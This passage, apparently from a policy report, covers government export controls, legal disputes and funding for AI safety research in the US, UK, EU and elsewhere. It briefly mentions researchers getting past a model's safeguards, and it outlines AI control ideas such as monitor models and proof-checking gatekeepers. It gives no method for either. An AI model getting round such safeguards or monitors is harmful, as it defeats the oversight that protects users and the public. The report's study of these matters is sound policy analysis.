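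It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the customer sends a question and gets an answer but never sees the weights. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its controls, and it has said that potential access to technology does not by itself count as releasing it. The department's best argument for controlling remote use is probably distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. The essay in Harvard Law Review counters that engineers can also work backwards from object code to source code, yet the rules on deemed exports still leave object code out. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law does not cover it, but a bill passed by one chamber is fairly weak evidence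 of what an older law means.

The department had a much stronger case for applying the order to Anthropic employees who worked with the weights themselves, because giving someone the weights is probably a release of technology. Rozenshtein points out that some of these employees might have been needed to fix the problem.

Anthropic trained a new filter that it said blocked the Amazon method more than 99% of the time. On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of American companies and agencies. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the change also covered those organisations' foreign staff and Anthropic's own. By then, Anthropic's foreign employees had been shut out for two weeks while the company repaired the safeguards. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and public access to Fable returned the next day.

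In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the export bureau, told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk and had not needed review by other departments. He said that the part of the Commerce Department that includes CAISI did such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true if CAISI tested the old safeguards only after the order, or if officials thought that even strong safeguards were not enough. The government has not published an evaluation that would settle the question.

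No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an American company with a product built on Fable, sued on 23 June, but Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that it dropped the case once access returned. The cases of The Progressive and Daniel Bernstein had ended in much the same way. In 2020 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit dismissed a constitutional challenge to arms export licensing because it found the plaintiff did not need a licence for what he wanted to do. An agency can therefore use a doubtful power for a few weeks and withdraw its order before a judge decides whether it had that power.

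### Researchers who depend on somebody else's access

University researchers had no part in the dispute between Anthropic and the government, but they lost access to Fable along with everyone else. The letter was not addressed to them, so they had no licence to apply for and little to appeal against. Researchers looking only for software flaws could switch to another model, as many of the protesters did, but those studying Fable's own safeguards had to wait.

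The controls affected foreign governments too. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it within days. The controls also shut out AI safety institutes outside the United States, and the organisations that regained access on 26 June were all American.

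Companies can exclude outsiders without a government order. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing, though it had given it to similar American organisations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* calls this the first time the institute had missed a pre-launch test of an Anthropic model. The company has not explained why. British officials reportedly saw a wider protectionist trend among American developers, but the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before, so any such trend did not include every developer.

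The June order may also have made safety testing riskier for the people who do it. The Amazon researchers did what outside testers are supposed to do, and the result was a worldwide shutdown. Companies might now allow fewer outside tests, and testers might hesitate to tell the government about minor flaws. Anthropic has since invited security researchers to report ways around Fable's safeguards, and it is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating their severity. But Anthropic's new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which inconveniences legitimate security researchers.

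After the order, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, computing power for testing and staff for joint research. These promises are voluntary, like the testing framework in the president's executive order of 2 June. But Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow that framework.

### Vetting people instead of excluding foreigners

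On 5 June, a week before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in the military and intelligence agencies. It is mainly meant to make them adopt AI faster, but it also tells them to protect frontier models from foreign theft and manipulation. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* lists the help that the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies must organise for "willing" companies within 120 days, by 3 October. This help includes threat intelligence, joint attempts to break into systems, and staff vetting.

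The memorandum directs agencies, not researchers, and a company can decline the government's help. But a company that accepts it may let government checks influence whom it hires or which employees can handle the weights. An employee who fails such a check might never learn why. The offer also does little for a foreign doctoral student whose university wants to work with these companies.

*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) argues that checks based on individual risk would let American laboratories keep recruiting the world's best researchers while protecting national security. A rule based on nationality, like the June order, is quick to apply, but it excludes many harmless people and misses disloyal citizens such as Theodore Hall, who was born in New York and gave the Soviet Union secrets from Los Alamos. Individual checks take time and can also fail, as several did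 with Klaus Fuchs, another Soviet spy at Los Alamos.

The government can also keep researchers out of the country. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that the US government believes support China's military. Applicants can do little to challenge a refusal in court. In 1972 American professors argued that the First Amendment gave them a right to hear Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom the government would not admit for a lecture tour. The Supreme Court ruled against them because the government had given a legitimate reason for excluding him, and it did not weigh that reason against their interest in hearing him. A laboratory would face the same obstacle if it challenged the refusal of a visa to a foreign alignment researcher it wanted to hire.

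### Britain and the European Union

Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute work for a government department, so the Official Secrets Act 1989 applies to them. Under the Act, officials and government contractors commit a crime if they disclose certain kinds of information without permission, including information likely to help somebody commit an offence. A list of prompts that made a model help with a cyberattack could well qualify. The maximum sentence is two years, and the accused can't argue that the disclosure was in the public interest. Under the National Security Act 2023, people who have never worked for the government can also be imprisoned, for up to life, but only if they disclose protected information for a purpose that they know, or ought to know, is harmful to the United Kingdom.

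British academics' right to free expression comes from the Human Rights Act, not a constitutional guarantee like the First Amendment, and can be restricted where necessary and proportionate. The Export Control Act 2002 also bars ministers from using export controls to interfere with publication or ordinary scientific communication more than is necessary. This protection is in statute, whereas the comparable American exemption is in regulations that the Commerce Department can rewrite. Depending on their nationality, foreign researchers in sensitive technical subjects may still need a security certificate before they can get a British visa.

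The EU's AI Act, which mainly regulates AI products, contains a different kind of research exemption. The act does not apply to AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. Nor does it apply to research and testing before a product goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A university can therefore train a deliberately deceptive model to study deception without meeting the safety requirements for a commercial one, but the exemption ends if it later turns the model into a product.

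The exemption does not entitle researchers to use anybody else's model. The act lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models to evaluate them, and appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. An academic can get access this way only if the Commission appoints her, and she would have to keep the company's trade secrets and source code confidential.

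## Which AI safety research do governments pay for?

Several governments pay for AI safety research, and choosing the projects gives officials a steadier influence on the field than legal powers, which few governments have used against safety researchers. Britain and the United States run the best-known programmes. Both fund research on controlling AI systems and protecting them from attack, and both have focused more on national security since 2023. The programmes are small and change often, and private donors or AI companies have helped fund two of them.

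### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and was backing 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. Researchers can also ask for computing time, which Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025) values at up to £5 million. Companies can also apply, but may receive venture capital instead of a grant.

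According to the guide for applicants, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the fund will pay for research on preventing an AI system from endangering people's security even when it tries to, which the field calls control, and on designing systems that don't try. For example, a company that lets an AI model write its software could have a second model check every change before it takes effect, or it could train the first model to have no tendency to insert flaws.

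AISI also published a longer agenda of open problems, *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* (Hilton, 2025), and says it deliberately chose areas it thinks the AI safety community underrates. It is therefore trying to change the field's priorities as well as enlarge the field. Under the guide, applicants can also propose new ideas outside the agenda, even policy research, but every proposal has to pass a test of relevance.

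The winners include mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three of the projects. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and information affect people's choices, will apply the same mathematics to AI systems, including to what a system should be made to forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford will test a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training. Nobody can predict which of many possible solutions today's optimisers will settle on, but the new one follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training towards safer results. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another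 checks them.

In all three cases the researchers applied their existing methods to a new problem. This is a smaller shift than the 30% change of direction that Myers estimated would cost $4 million, which may be why grants averaging £450,000 could attract them.

### Who chose the 60 projects

AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. According to the applicants' guide, AISI researchers judge the short first applications and then help the shortlisted teams improve their plans. A panel that excludes those researchers assesses the full proposals, and a selection board makes the decision.

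AISI staff therefore rejected about seven in eight applicants before the independent panel saw any applications, and the timetable allowed roughly a week for this. Rejected applicants got no individual feedback. The funding is only partly arm's-length, because the staff who made the first cut were specialists rather than ministers, but they work for a government department and had helped to define the problems.

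The fund's advisory board has seven members. Bengio, Shafi Goldwasser, Zico Kolter and Andrea Lincoln are computer scientists, Marcelo Mattar is a psychologist, Buck Shlegeris runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind. The government calls the board the project's leader, but the published procedure gives it no role in choosing projects. That matters because Bengio's own organisation won a grant, and Kolter joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024. In such a small field, a board without such ties would probably lack expertise. The guide says conflicts of interest will be considered but does not explain how.

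OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the money added in February 2026. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business are also backers. OpenAI said its contribution would not influence how projects are chosen, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. But the applicants' guide, written before OpenAI joined, warns that "certain funders", which it does not name, may add their own scoring methods. A company could therefore have some say over which projects its own money pays for without affecting the rest.

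The guide also leaves publication restrictions to be settled case by case, depending on the funder. American researchers with federal grants for fundamental research have had a clearer promise about publication since 1985. No evidence has emerged that a backer of the Alignment Project blocked a proposal or a paper.

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) promised a second round of *The Alignment Project* for the summer. It later wrote on the project's page, without giving a reason, that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. This is a setback for researchers who had planned to revise and resubmit rejected proposals, as the guide had said they could.

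### From "Safety" to "Security"

AISI had changed its name five months before it launched the fund. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. The government said the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also said the institute would set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office.

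The clearest loss was research on bias. The institute's early plans had included testing models for effects on society such as unfair treatment of different groups. Public support for this research continued outside the institute. A British researcher who studied bias in hiring software could still apply, for example, to Responsible AI UK, a £31 million programme that the country's main public research funder had started in 2023.

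Funding for alignment research grew after the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's Alignment Project is much larger than its earlier grant schemes, such as the Challenge Fund, which offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project. But the stated reason for funding alignment is now the danger to collective security, so it is harder for applicants to justify work on milder harms.

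### Safeguarded AI

Britain's other large programme is Safeguarded AI, run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the government set up to make risky bets on new technology. ARIA gives its programme directors unusual freedom to choose projects and change course. Safeguarded AI was given a budget of £59 million and the very ambitious aim of developing an AI "gatekeeper" that could restrain other AI systems (ARIA, 2025).

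Suppose an AI system proposes a schedule for a country's power stations. Under the gatekeeper scheme, engineers first write a mathematical model of the grid and a list of outcomes to avoid. The AI system must then prove that, according to the model, the chance of a blackout stays below an agreed limit. The gatekeeper checks the proof and blocks the schedule if the proof fails. The guarantee depends on how accurate the model of the grid is, but a human inspector does not have to understand how the AI system reached its answer.

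In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have paid a dedicated team to develop the necessary AI. David Dalrymple, the programme director, explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Commercial models were improving faster than he had expected, so he thought many of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon exist anyway. He already thought it more likely than not that he would reject every applicant. When he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer suggested stopping at once, and the chief executive agreed in a single call. The application deadline was close, so teams had presumably already spent weeks on their bids.

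ARIA moved the £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, to open-source tools for formal verification. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a program does what its designers specified in every possible case, whereas ordinary testing covers only the cases somebody thought to try. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds a political reason for the change in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026: timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

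One of Dalrymple's examples of the new work is a firewall with a proof that it is secure, which could protect a water system from human or AI attackers. This is still safety research, because it would prevent serious harm from AI, but it does much less to make AI systems themselves behave as intended, which was the original aim. ARIA explained its reasons publicly and with unusual frankness, but a few people changed the purpose of a national programme in a couple of conversations.

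### American money moves towards defence

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced its first programme devoted to AI safety in February 2023. It partnered with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a foundation with the same donors. According to NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the programme's planned budget was $20 million over two years. Researchers could get up to $800,000 for three years or up to $1.5 million for four. Employees of the two donor organisations could not take part in any proposal.

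Applicants had to define precisely what "safe" meant for their system and provide rigorous evidence that it met the definition. Making a system more accurate or protecting it from attackers did not count. NSF announced the first $10.9 million for 11 projects. Most concerned robots, vehicles, power grids or general methods for systems that learn. One group planned to invent rare but realistic traffic situations in which self-driving software might fail. Only two projects, one at Harvard and one shared by UCLA and the University of Illinois, were plainly about generative AI such as chatbots. NSF has since archived the call, which has no direct successor.

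The next American programme grew out of the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan called for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to lead work with CAISI and NSF on interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs), control, and adversarial robustness (working properly under deliberate attack). It also called for agencies to make these subjects priorities in the national AI research plan, hold a competition in which academics look for flaws in AI systems, and support the science of evaluations. Its main argument was that armed forces and intelligence agencies can't rely on systems whose behaviour nobody can predict.

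DARPA and NSF announced the resulting programme, AI Forge, in June 2026. DARPA (2026) presents it as research that meets national security needs and that companies are not already doing. At a workshop, eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence, intelligence and other government bodies helped to define the problems. They listed 15 challenges, which the organisers will revisit every six months, according to NSF. The agencies asked universities what they could contribute only after this list was made.

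University teams can get $750,000 to $3 million or more from AI Forge for projects of up to a year. The Pentagon has put the programme at $40 million, which would pay for 13 to 53 projects of the usual size, in a press release reprinted as The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the programme's website, lists 129 participating institutions but no active projects. The first funding cycle has closed, and the organisers have added a fourth subject, AI assurance.

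AI Forge gives researchers less freedom than NSF's 2023 programme, which let academics define their own safety problem and gave them three or four years to work on it. AI Forge offers one year, too short for a doctorate, to work on a problem chosen by agencies and companies. The 2023 call excluded research on attackers, which is now one of the main subjects. But researchers who worry about AI escaping human control also want better interpretability and control, and they may get more money for that work from defence officials than they did from NSF.

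DARPA opened another American programme, CLARA, in February 2026. It will combine machine learning with automated reasoning so that researchers can check a system's conclusions as they would a proof (Daigle, 2026, *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*). TRAILS, a university institute with a $20 million award from NSF and NIST, studies public trust in AI and the accountability of those who use it. In August 2026 it gave five teams a total of about $515,000 (Ventsias, 2026, *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition*). One team will study whether, after an AI failure, explanations that fit people's values restore trust better than technical detail does.

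The White House's proposed budget for 2027 would cut NSF's regular funding by about 54%, to $3.96 billion. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) sets aside $655 million for AI, 32% less than the $965 million in 2025, so AI would lose less than most subjects. These sums cover everything from robotics to teaching, and only a small part is for safety. The request lists interpretability, control and robustness among the subjects NSF will support, in the same words as the Action Plan. The 2026 request listed explainability and robustness, and the change may reflect new priorities or only new wording.

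The proposal would also end funding for NSF's social science directorate, according to Political Science Now's *A Review and Analysis of the FY2027 President's Budget Request*. That could hurt research on how people and institutions respond to AI. But the budget is only a request, and Congress rejected similar proposals the year before, according to *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF* (Zhang, 2026). The administration is more enthusiastic about using AI than about making it safe. It has promised $5 billion for AI in scientific research while overall federal science funding declines, Scientific American reported.

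### Canada, the European Union and Singapore

Canada founded its AI Safety Institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity, chooses among proposals from academics, while the government's National Research Council runs projects that officials request. The European Union pays for work on explainable and reliable AI through its general research budget. In 2025 its AI Office also offered contracts worth about €9 million for help testing models for dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The contractors do work that the office needs to enforce the AI Act, so they have little freedom to choose their questions. Singapore put S$50 million into a centre for trustworthy technology at Nanyang Technological University in 2022 and made the centre its national AI safety institute two years later.

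The yearly sums below are averages where a programme runs for several years.

| Programme | Yearly sum | Topics | Who selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project (UK) | £27 million in a single round | Alignment and control | AISI staff, then an expert panel and a selection board |
| Safeguarded AI (UK) | About £17 million | Mathematical proofs of safety, now mainly for cybersecurity | ARIA's programme director |
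| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US, closed) | $10 million planned | Reliability of systems that learn | NSF, advised by outside reviewers |
| AI Forge (US) | $40 million in total | Interpretability, control, robustness, assurance | Agencies, with companies and universities in an advisory forum |
| TRAILS (US) | About $4 million | Trust and accountability | The institute itself |
| AI Safety Institute (Canada) | C$10 million | Alignment, testing, misuse | CIFAR and the National Research Council |
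| AI Office safety contracts (EU) | About €3 million | Tests for dangerous abilities | Commission officials |
| AI Safety Institute (Singapore) | About S$10 million | Testing and trustworthy technology | The host university and government funders |

### Public, donor and company money

Nobody publishes a reliable total for any type of funder, so the comparison is rough. The programmes in the table that are still running come to about $120 million, if the Alignment Project and AI Forge each count as one year's spending. This estimate is generous, because the Alignment Project has no second round yet and part of its money is private. But it leaves out China, general research grants that happen to support safety work, and research by government staff. AISI alone has had a budget of about £66 million a year, most of it for its own work.

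Donors spend a similar amount on grants. Outside tallies for 2024 put philanthropic spending on AI safety at very roughly $100 million, more than half of it from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Open Philanthropy offered $40 million in a single call for technical research in early 2025, so the total has probably grown. AI companies and donors also set up a joint fund, which is much smaller. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients who shared just over $5 million.

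Companies probably spend the most on AI safety research, but they spend it on their own staff. They don't publish the amount, and any estimate depends on whether it includes work such as training with human feedback. If the leading developers together employ 300 safety researchers, and each costs $1 million a year in pay and computing, the total is $300 million. Both numbers are guesses, but even half that total would exceed the public grants.

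Public money therefore matters most to researchers who don't want to work for a company and who study subjects that donors overlook. An American academic who wants to study interpretability can apply to several funders, but the Alignment Project may have been the only option for an economist with an idea about AI incentives and no connections to the safety community.

### What is missing from the calls

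None of the programmes above has a call for proposals on whether AI systems could have interests that deserve protection, how inspectors could confirm that a company or country had stopped training a forbidden model, or whether AI companies keep their safety promises. An applicant might get funding for one of these subjects from the Alignment Project, which accepts policy research, but would have to connect it to alignment or control.

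Some funders clearly chose to leave a subject out. British ministers removed bias from AISI's remit. NSF excluded attacks from its 2023 programme, though it had a separate cybersecurity programme. Defence agencies and companies wrote the AI Forge list before any university could apply, so its omissions can't be due to a shortage of applicants.

It is less clear why NSF's first awards included so little on chatbots. The call was open to such work, but applications were due only six months after the release of ChatGPT, when few academics had relevant results to build on. The requirement for precise safety guarantees also favoured engineers who work on robots and vehicles, and may have deterred chatbot researchers. Those engineers can often define a crash precisely, but nobody has an equally precise definition of a harmful conversation.

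In Britain, rules about eligibility and timing can also favour established researchers with a team already in place over newcomers. A doctoral student could not lead an Alignment Project application unless her university also employed her, and the fund would not pay for a full doctorate. The guide recommended that projects funded directly by AISI last only four to six months, and it warned that applicants without a research record were less likely to succeed.

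The 60 awards alone don't show whether the Alignment Project rejected applications on the missing subjects or received none. AISI could clarify this by publishing how many of the 800 applications fell under each topic, without naming rejected applicants.

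## How have political conditions on US grants affected AI safety research?

American researchers who study misinformation or unfair bias in AI lost federal support in 2025 because the new administration objected to their subjects. The administration's stated policy supported research on making AI systems reliable and controllable, but researchers doing this work still had to cope with disputes over their universities, staff cuts at the funding agencies and doubts about which words officials would tolerate.

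### A new agreement for the AI Safety Institute's partners

In early March 2025 NIST sent a revised agreement to members of the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that helped the US institute develop tests. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a reprint of a WIRED report, describes the changes. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and had dropped work on tools for tracing where content comes from and labelling AI-generated content. Instead it asked members to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

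Much of this wording came from an order President Trump signed in January, which gives "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security" as the aims of American dominance in AI (Federal Register, 2025). In *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*, Smith (2025) traces the phrase about ideological bias to the same order and argues instead that bias in AI is a scientific matter.

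Biometric Update, a trade publication, reported that NIST had told scientists to remove all references to the three terms from their objectives. WIRED described a milder change, in which NIST altered what it asked of its partners but did not forbid them to study anything. Nobody lost a grant, because agencies cannot legally pay outside partners under this type of agreement. NIST alone set the agreement's conditions, and a member who disliked them could complain or leave.

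The consortium has since moved further from its original purpose. In 2026 NIST renamed it and gave it a focus on "AI innovation and adoption", according to The National (2026). Its six task groups still do technical work on measurement and evaluation, but NIST dropped the technical work on tracing and labelling AI content, along with the work on fairness.

Outside groups were also looking for these terms in the institute's work. On 7 March 2025, Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative Christian legal organisation, requested the institute's documents from the previous two years that contained terms such as "misinformation" and "harmful bias". A government scientist who expects such requests has a reason to avoid those terms even in work with no political content.

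### The grants NSF cancelled

On 18 April 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced that it was cancelling grants that did not fit its priorities, such as those on diversity programmes and "misinformation/disinformation". It said it would no longer support research on combating misinformation that could be used to restrict Americans' speech in a way that "advances a preferred narrative about significant matters of public debate". By the end of May it had cancelled more than 1,000 grants. Education projects lost the most money, but NSF also cancelled grants to researchers building tools to detect false or manipulated content online.

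NSF told recipients in its letters that the decisions were final and could not be appealed, so some went to court. In June 2025 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ordered NSF and two other agencies to restore grants to University of California researchers. She found that the agencies had probably acted unlawfully by sending form letters without individual reasons, and had probably violated the First Amendment by cancelling some grants because of their viewpoint. In August an appeals court refused to suspend her order while the government appealed. But the same month a judge in New York refused to restore NSF grants for 16 states, partly because he thought they had sued in the wrong court.

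The Supreme Court took a similar view on 21 August 2025 in a case about NIH grants. It voted five to four to let the NIH stop paying while the case continued, because claims over cancelled grants probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears suits for money against the government. Ordinary federal courts could still review the policies behind the cancellations. A university may therefore have to challenge a policy in one court and seek its money in another, and it may have laid off the people who did the research before it wins.

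Judges reached similar results in two cases over Education Department grants in September 2026, according to Education Week's *Trump's Education Funding Maneuvers Were Illegal, Judges Rule* (2026). One judge found that the department had illegally cancelled grants for training teachers, writing that agencies may not penalise applications "based on the very criteria Congress expressly require the agency to promote". However, she had already decided that only the Court of Federal Claims could restore the money. In the other case, the White House budget office had attached footnotes to spending documents to make the department's research institute follow the president's order against diversity programmes. The judge found that the office had no power to do this.

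### Political appointees and peer review

On 7 August 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14332, which gives political appointees a say over "discretionary" grants, for which an agency chooses the recipients. Each agency head must appoint senior officials to review awards and calls for proposals. Awards must, "where applicable, demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities", and the grant rules proposed in 2026 contain the same condition, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney. These officials may take advice from scientific reviewers but must use their own judgement. The order gives rejected applicants no right of appeal.

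The effect of political conditions on an AI proposal depends largely on its subject. The White House made interpretability a priority in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, so researchers can cite the plan when proposing to study it. They can't cite the plan to support a study of whether hiring software treats women fairly, because it also recommended removing references to diversity and misinformation from NIST's guidelines on AI risk. In the same week, Trump barred agencies from buying AI models with "ideological agendas", according to Michigan Public (2025).

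### The proposal to rewrite the grant rules

On 29 May 2026 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and about 40 agencies proposed to write the president's order into the general rules for federal grants. Those rules are now guidance that each agency adopts separately. Under the proposal, OMB would turn them into a binding regulation and, where the law allowed, override an agency's own rules (Bradner, Crossan and colleagues, 2026, *OMB Rule Proposes Significant Changes to Federal Financial Assistance Requirements*). An appointee or a delegate would check every discretionary award before an agency issued it, and peer review would be only advisory.

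The proposed rule would also make it easier for agencies to cancel grants. They can already cancel a grant that no longer serves their goals, but only if its terms expressly allow that, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Comment RE*, a detailed objection to the proposal. The rule would let them end any grant that did not serve their priorities or the national interest "as they exist at the time of the termination". A four-year interpretability project could therefore lose its funding after a change of priorities, even if it had met every target. The agency would have to give the researchers only a brief summary of its reasons. They could not appeal to the agency, so their main option would be to go to court, as Mondaq's *OMB Calls For More Agency Discretion To Terminate Awards* (2026) points out.

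OMB's proposal would affect fairness research most directly. It would forbid using grant money to promote "theories that impose disparate-impact liability". Under this legal theory, a practice can be discriminatory if it harms one group more than another, even when nobody intended it. Computer scientists run a related test on hiring software, comparing the shares of male and female applicants it accepts. The ban concerns legal liability, so it does not clearly forbid such tests. A cautious university might stop them anyway, as CDC officials stopped gun research that the Dickey Amendment had not banned.

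Some provisions would also affect technical research. Researchers could not use federal money to collaborate with certain foreign countries or organisations unless a law specifically allowed it. The Federation of American Scientists expects universities to withdraw even from permitted collaborations, because the proposal does not clearly define which organisations it covers. Something similar has happened under the Wolf Amendment, a much narrower law that restricts NASA's cooperation with China. Researchers would also need prior approval to spend grant money on publication costs. AI researchers usually post papers online for free, so OMB's planned changes to the rules on conference costs could matter more to them.

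It is also unclear how appointees would handle the volume of awards. NSF makes roughly 8,300 a year, or about 33 every working day. Appointees could hardly read that many proposals closely, so they would probably rely on staff summaries or keyword searches. Keyword searches have already picked out grants by mistake. ProPublica found that a list of supposedly "woke" NSF grants published by Senator Ted Cruz included a device for treating severe bleeding, apparently because the description mentioned victims and trauma. The Washington Post reported in February 2025 that NSF staff were checking grants against a list of words that included "biases", which in machine learning can simply be numbers that a network adds to a calculation.

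The proposal drew almost half a million responses, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026). Senate Democrats argued that OMB had no authority to make such a regulation. Congress then temporarily blocked the rule through a spending bill, which passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48. Trump signed the bill on 2 September, according to Nonprofit Brief's *OMB Grant Rule Freeze Signed Into Law* (2026).

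The block stops OMB from finalising the rule, or a similar one, before 11 December 2026. It does not cancel the order of August 2025, and agencies have tried to put parts of the proposal into their own policies. After public comments, NSF removed from its draft the provisions that rested only on OMB's proposal. But AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026), an appeal by an association of biologists, warns that other agencies are still going ahead.

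Democrats will control Congress from January 2027. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) reports that Rosa DeLauro, who is likely to lead the House spending committee, has insisted that any final budget agreement must block the rule. At the start of December, Congress had still not agreed on a successor to the spending law that contained the block.

### From "artificial" to "super" intelligence

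On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which requires agencies to use the terms "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes a further instruction that the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms "in any applicable setting". The White House argues that "artificial" suggests imitation and understates what the systems can do.

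For now, the order changes only the name, since the new term covers exactly the technologies that the law already calls artificial intelligence. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that agencies need not revise existing grants, contracts or regulations. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition for Congress to put into law. A narrower definition could affect which projects qualify for funding.

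The order binds agencies, not applicants. It is unclear whether an agency's refusal to "acknowledge" the old term would affect a professor who writes "AI" in a proposal, though it would be strange for NSF to reject a proposal for that reason. Unless NSF did so, an applicant would have little to challenge in court.

Agencies have begun to use the new name for AI, "super intelligence". NSF now claims on its *Super Intelligence* page to have funded super intelligence research since the early 1960s, although the page's "funding in SI" link still ran a search for "artificial intelligence". In AI safety research, "superintelligence" already means a hypothetical system that surpasses people at practically everything. A call for research on "the safety of super intelligence" could now refer to such a system or to an ordinary chatbot, and applicants would have to work out which.

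### Who answers for the money

The administration mainly argues that elected officials, unlike peer reviewers, answer to voters for public spending. In its summary of the proposal, *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), OMB promises to prevent waste and hold recipients accountable. OMB also complains about grants that "promote a woke policy agenda", as quoted in Mondaq's *Proposed 2 C.F.R. Part 200 Changes* (2026).

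Supporters of the changes argue that politics had already influenced grants under President Biden. NIST's earlier agreement encouraged consortium members to look for discrimination by race, gender, age or wealth. In 2024 Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee accused NSF of paying for AI tools that would censor speech online. Cruz claimed that more than a quarter of the agency's new grants that year promoted left-wing causes, but his figure is unreliable because he counted projects like the bleeding device. The censorship complaint has some substance, because people running a programme against misinformation have to decide which disputed claims are false.

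Both administrations wanted researchers to look for bias, though of different kinds, and some of the same methods can test for both. A researcher can change "he" to "she" in a job application, or "Republican" to "Democrat", to see whether a model's answer changes. Smith's argument that bias is a scientific matter is strongest for measurements like these, but science can't determine how large a difference is acceptable or which groups matter most.

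AIBS argues that Congress created the grant programmes and has long supported merit review, so the rule would transfer power from one elected branch to another. The Federation of American Scientists agrees with the administration that peer review has become slow and risk-averse, but objects that an appointee's review would add another delay, with no deadline, clear criteria or appeal. If OMB insists on such reviews, the federation wants appointees to decide within 30 days, apply only criteria published in advance, and explain each rejection in writing.

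Those changes would leave elected officials in charge and make their decisions easier to see. The administration's accountability argument is weaker without the changes, because voters can't judge a decision if even the rejected applicant doesn't know who made it.

### What happened to technical safety research

The administration's stated priorities do not suggest that it is trying to cut research on reliability or alignment, since both the Action Plan and the AI Forge programme favour technical safety work. TRAILS was still awarding seed grants in August 2026, and NSF's larger network of AI institutes also continues. An NSF official called the network "extremely successful" in January, according to FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda*. The end of NSF's 2023 safety programme is poor evidence of a cut, because the agency had planned for the programme to last only two years.

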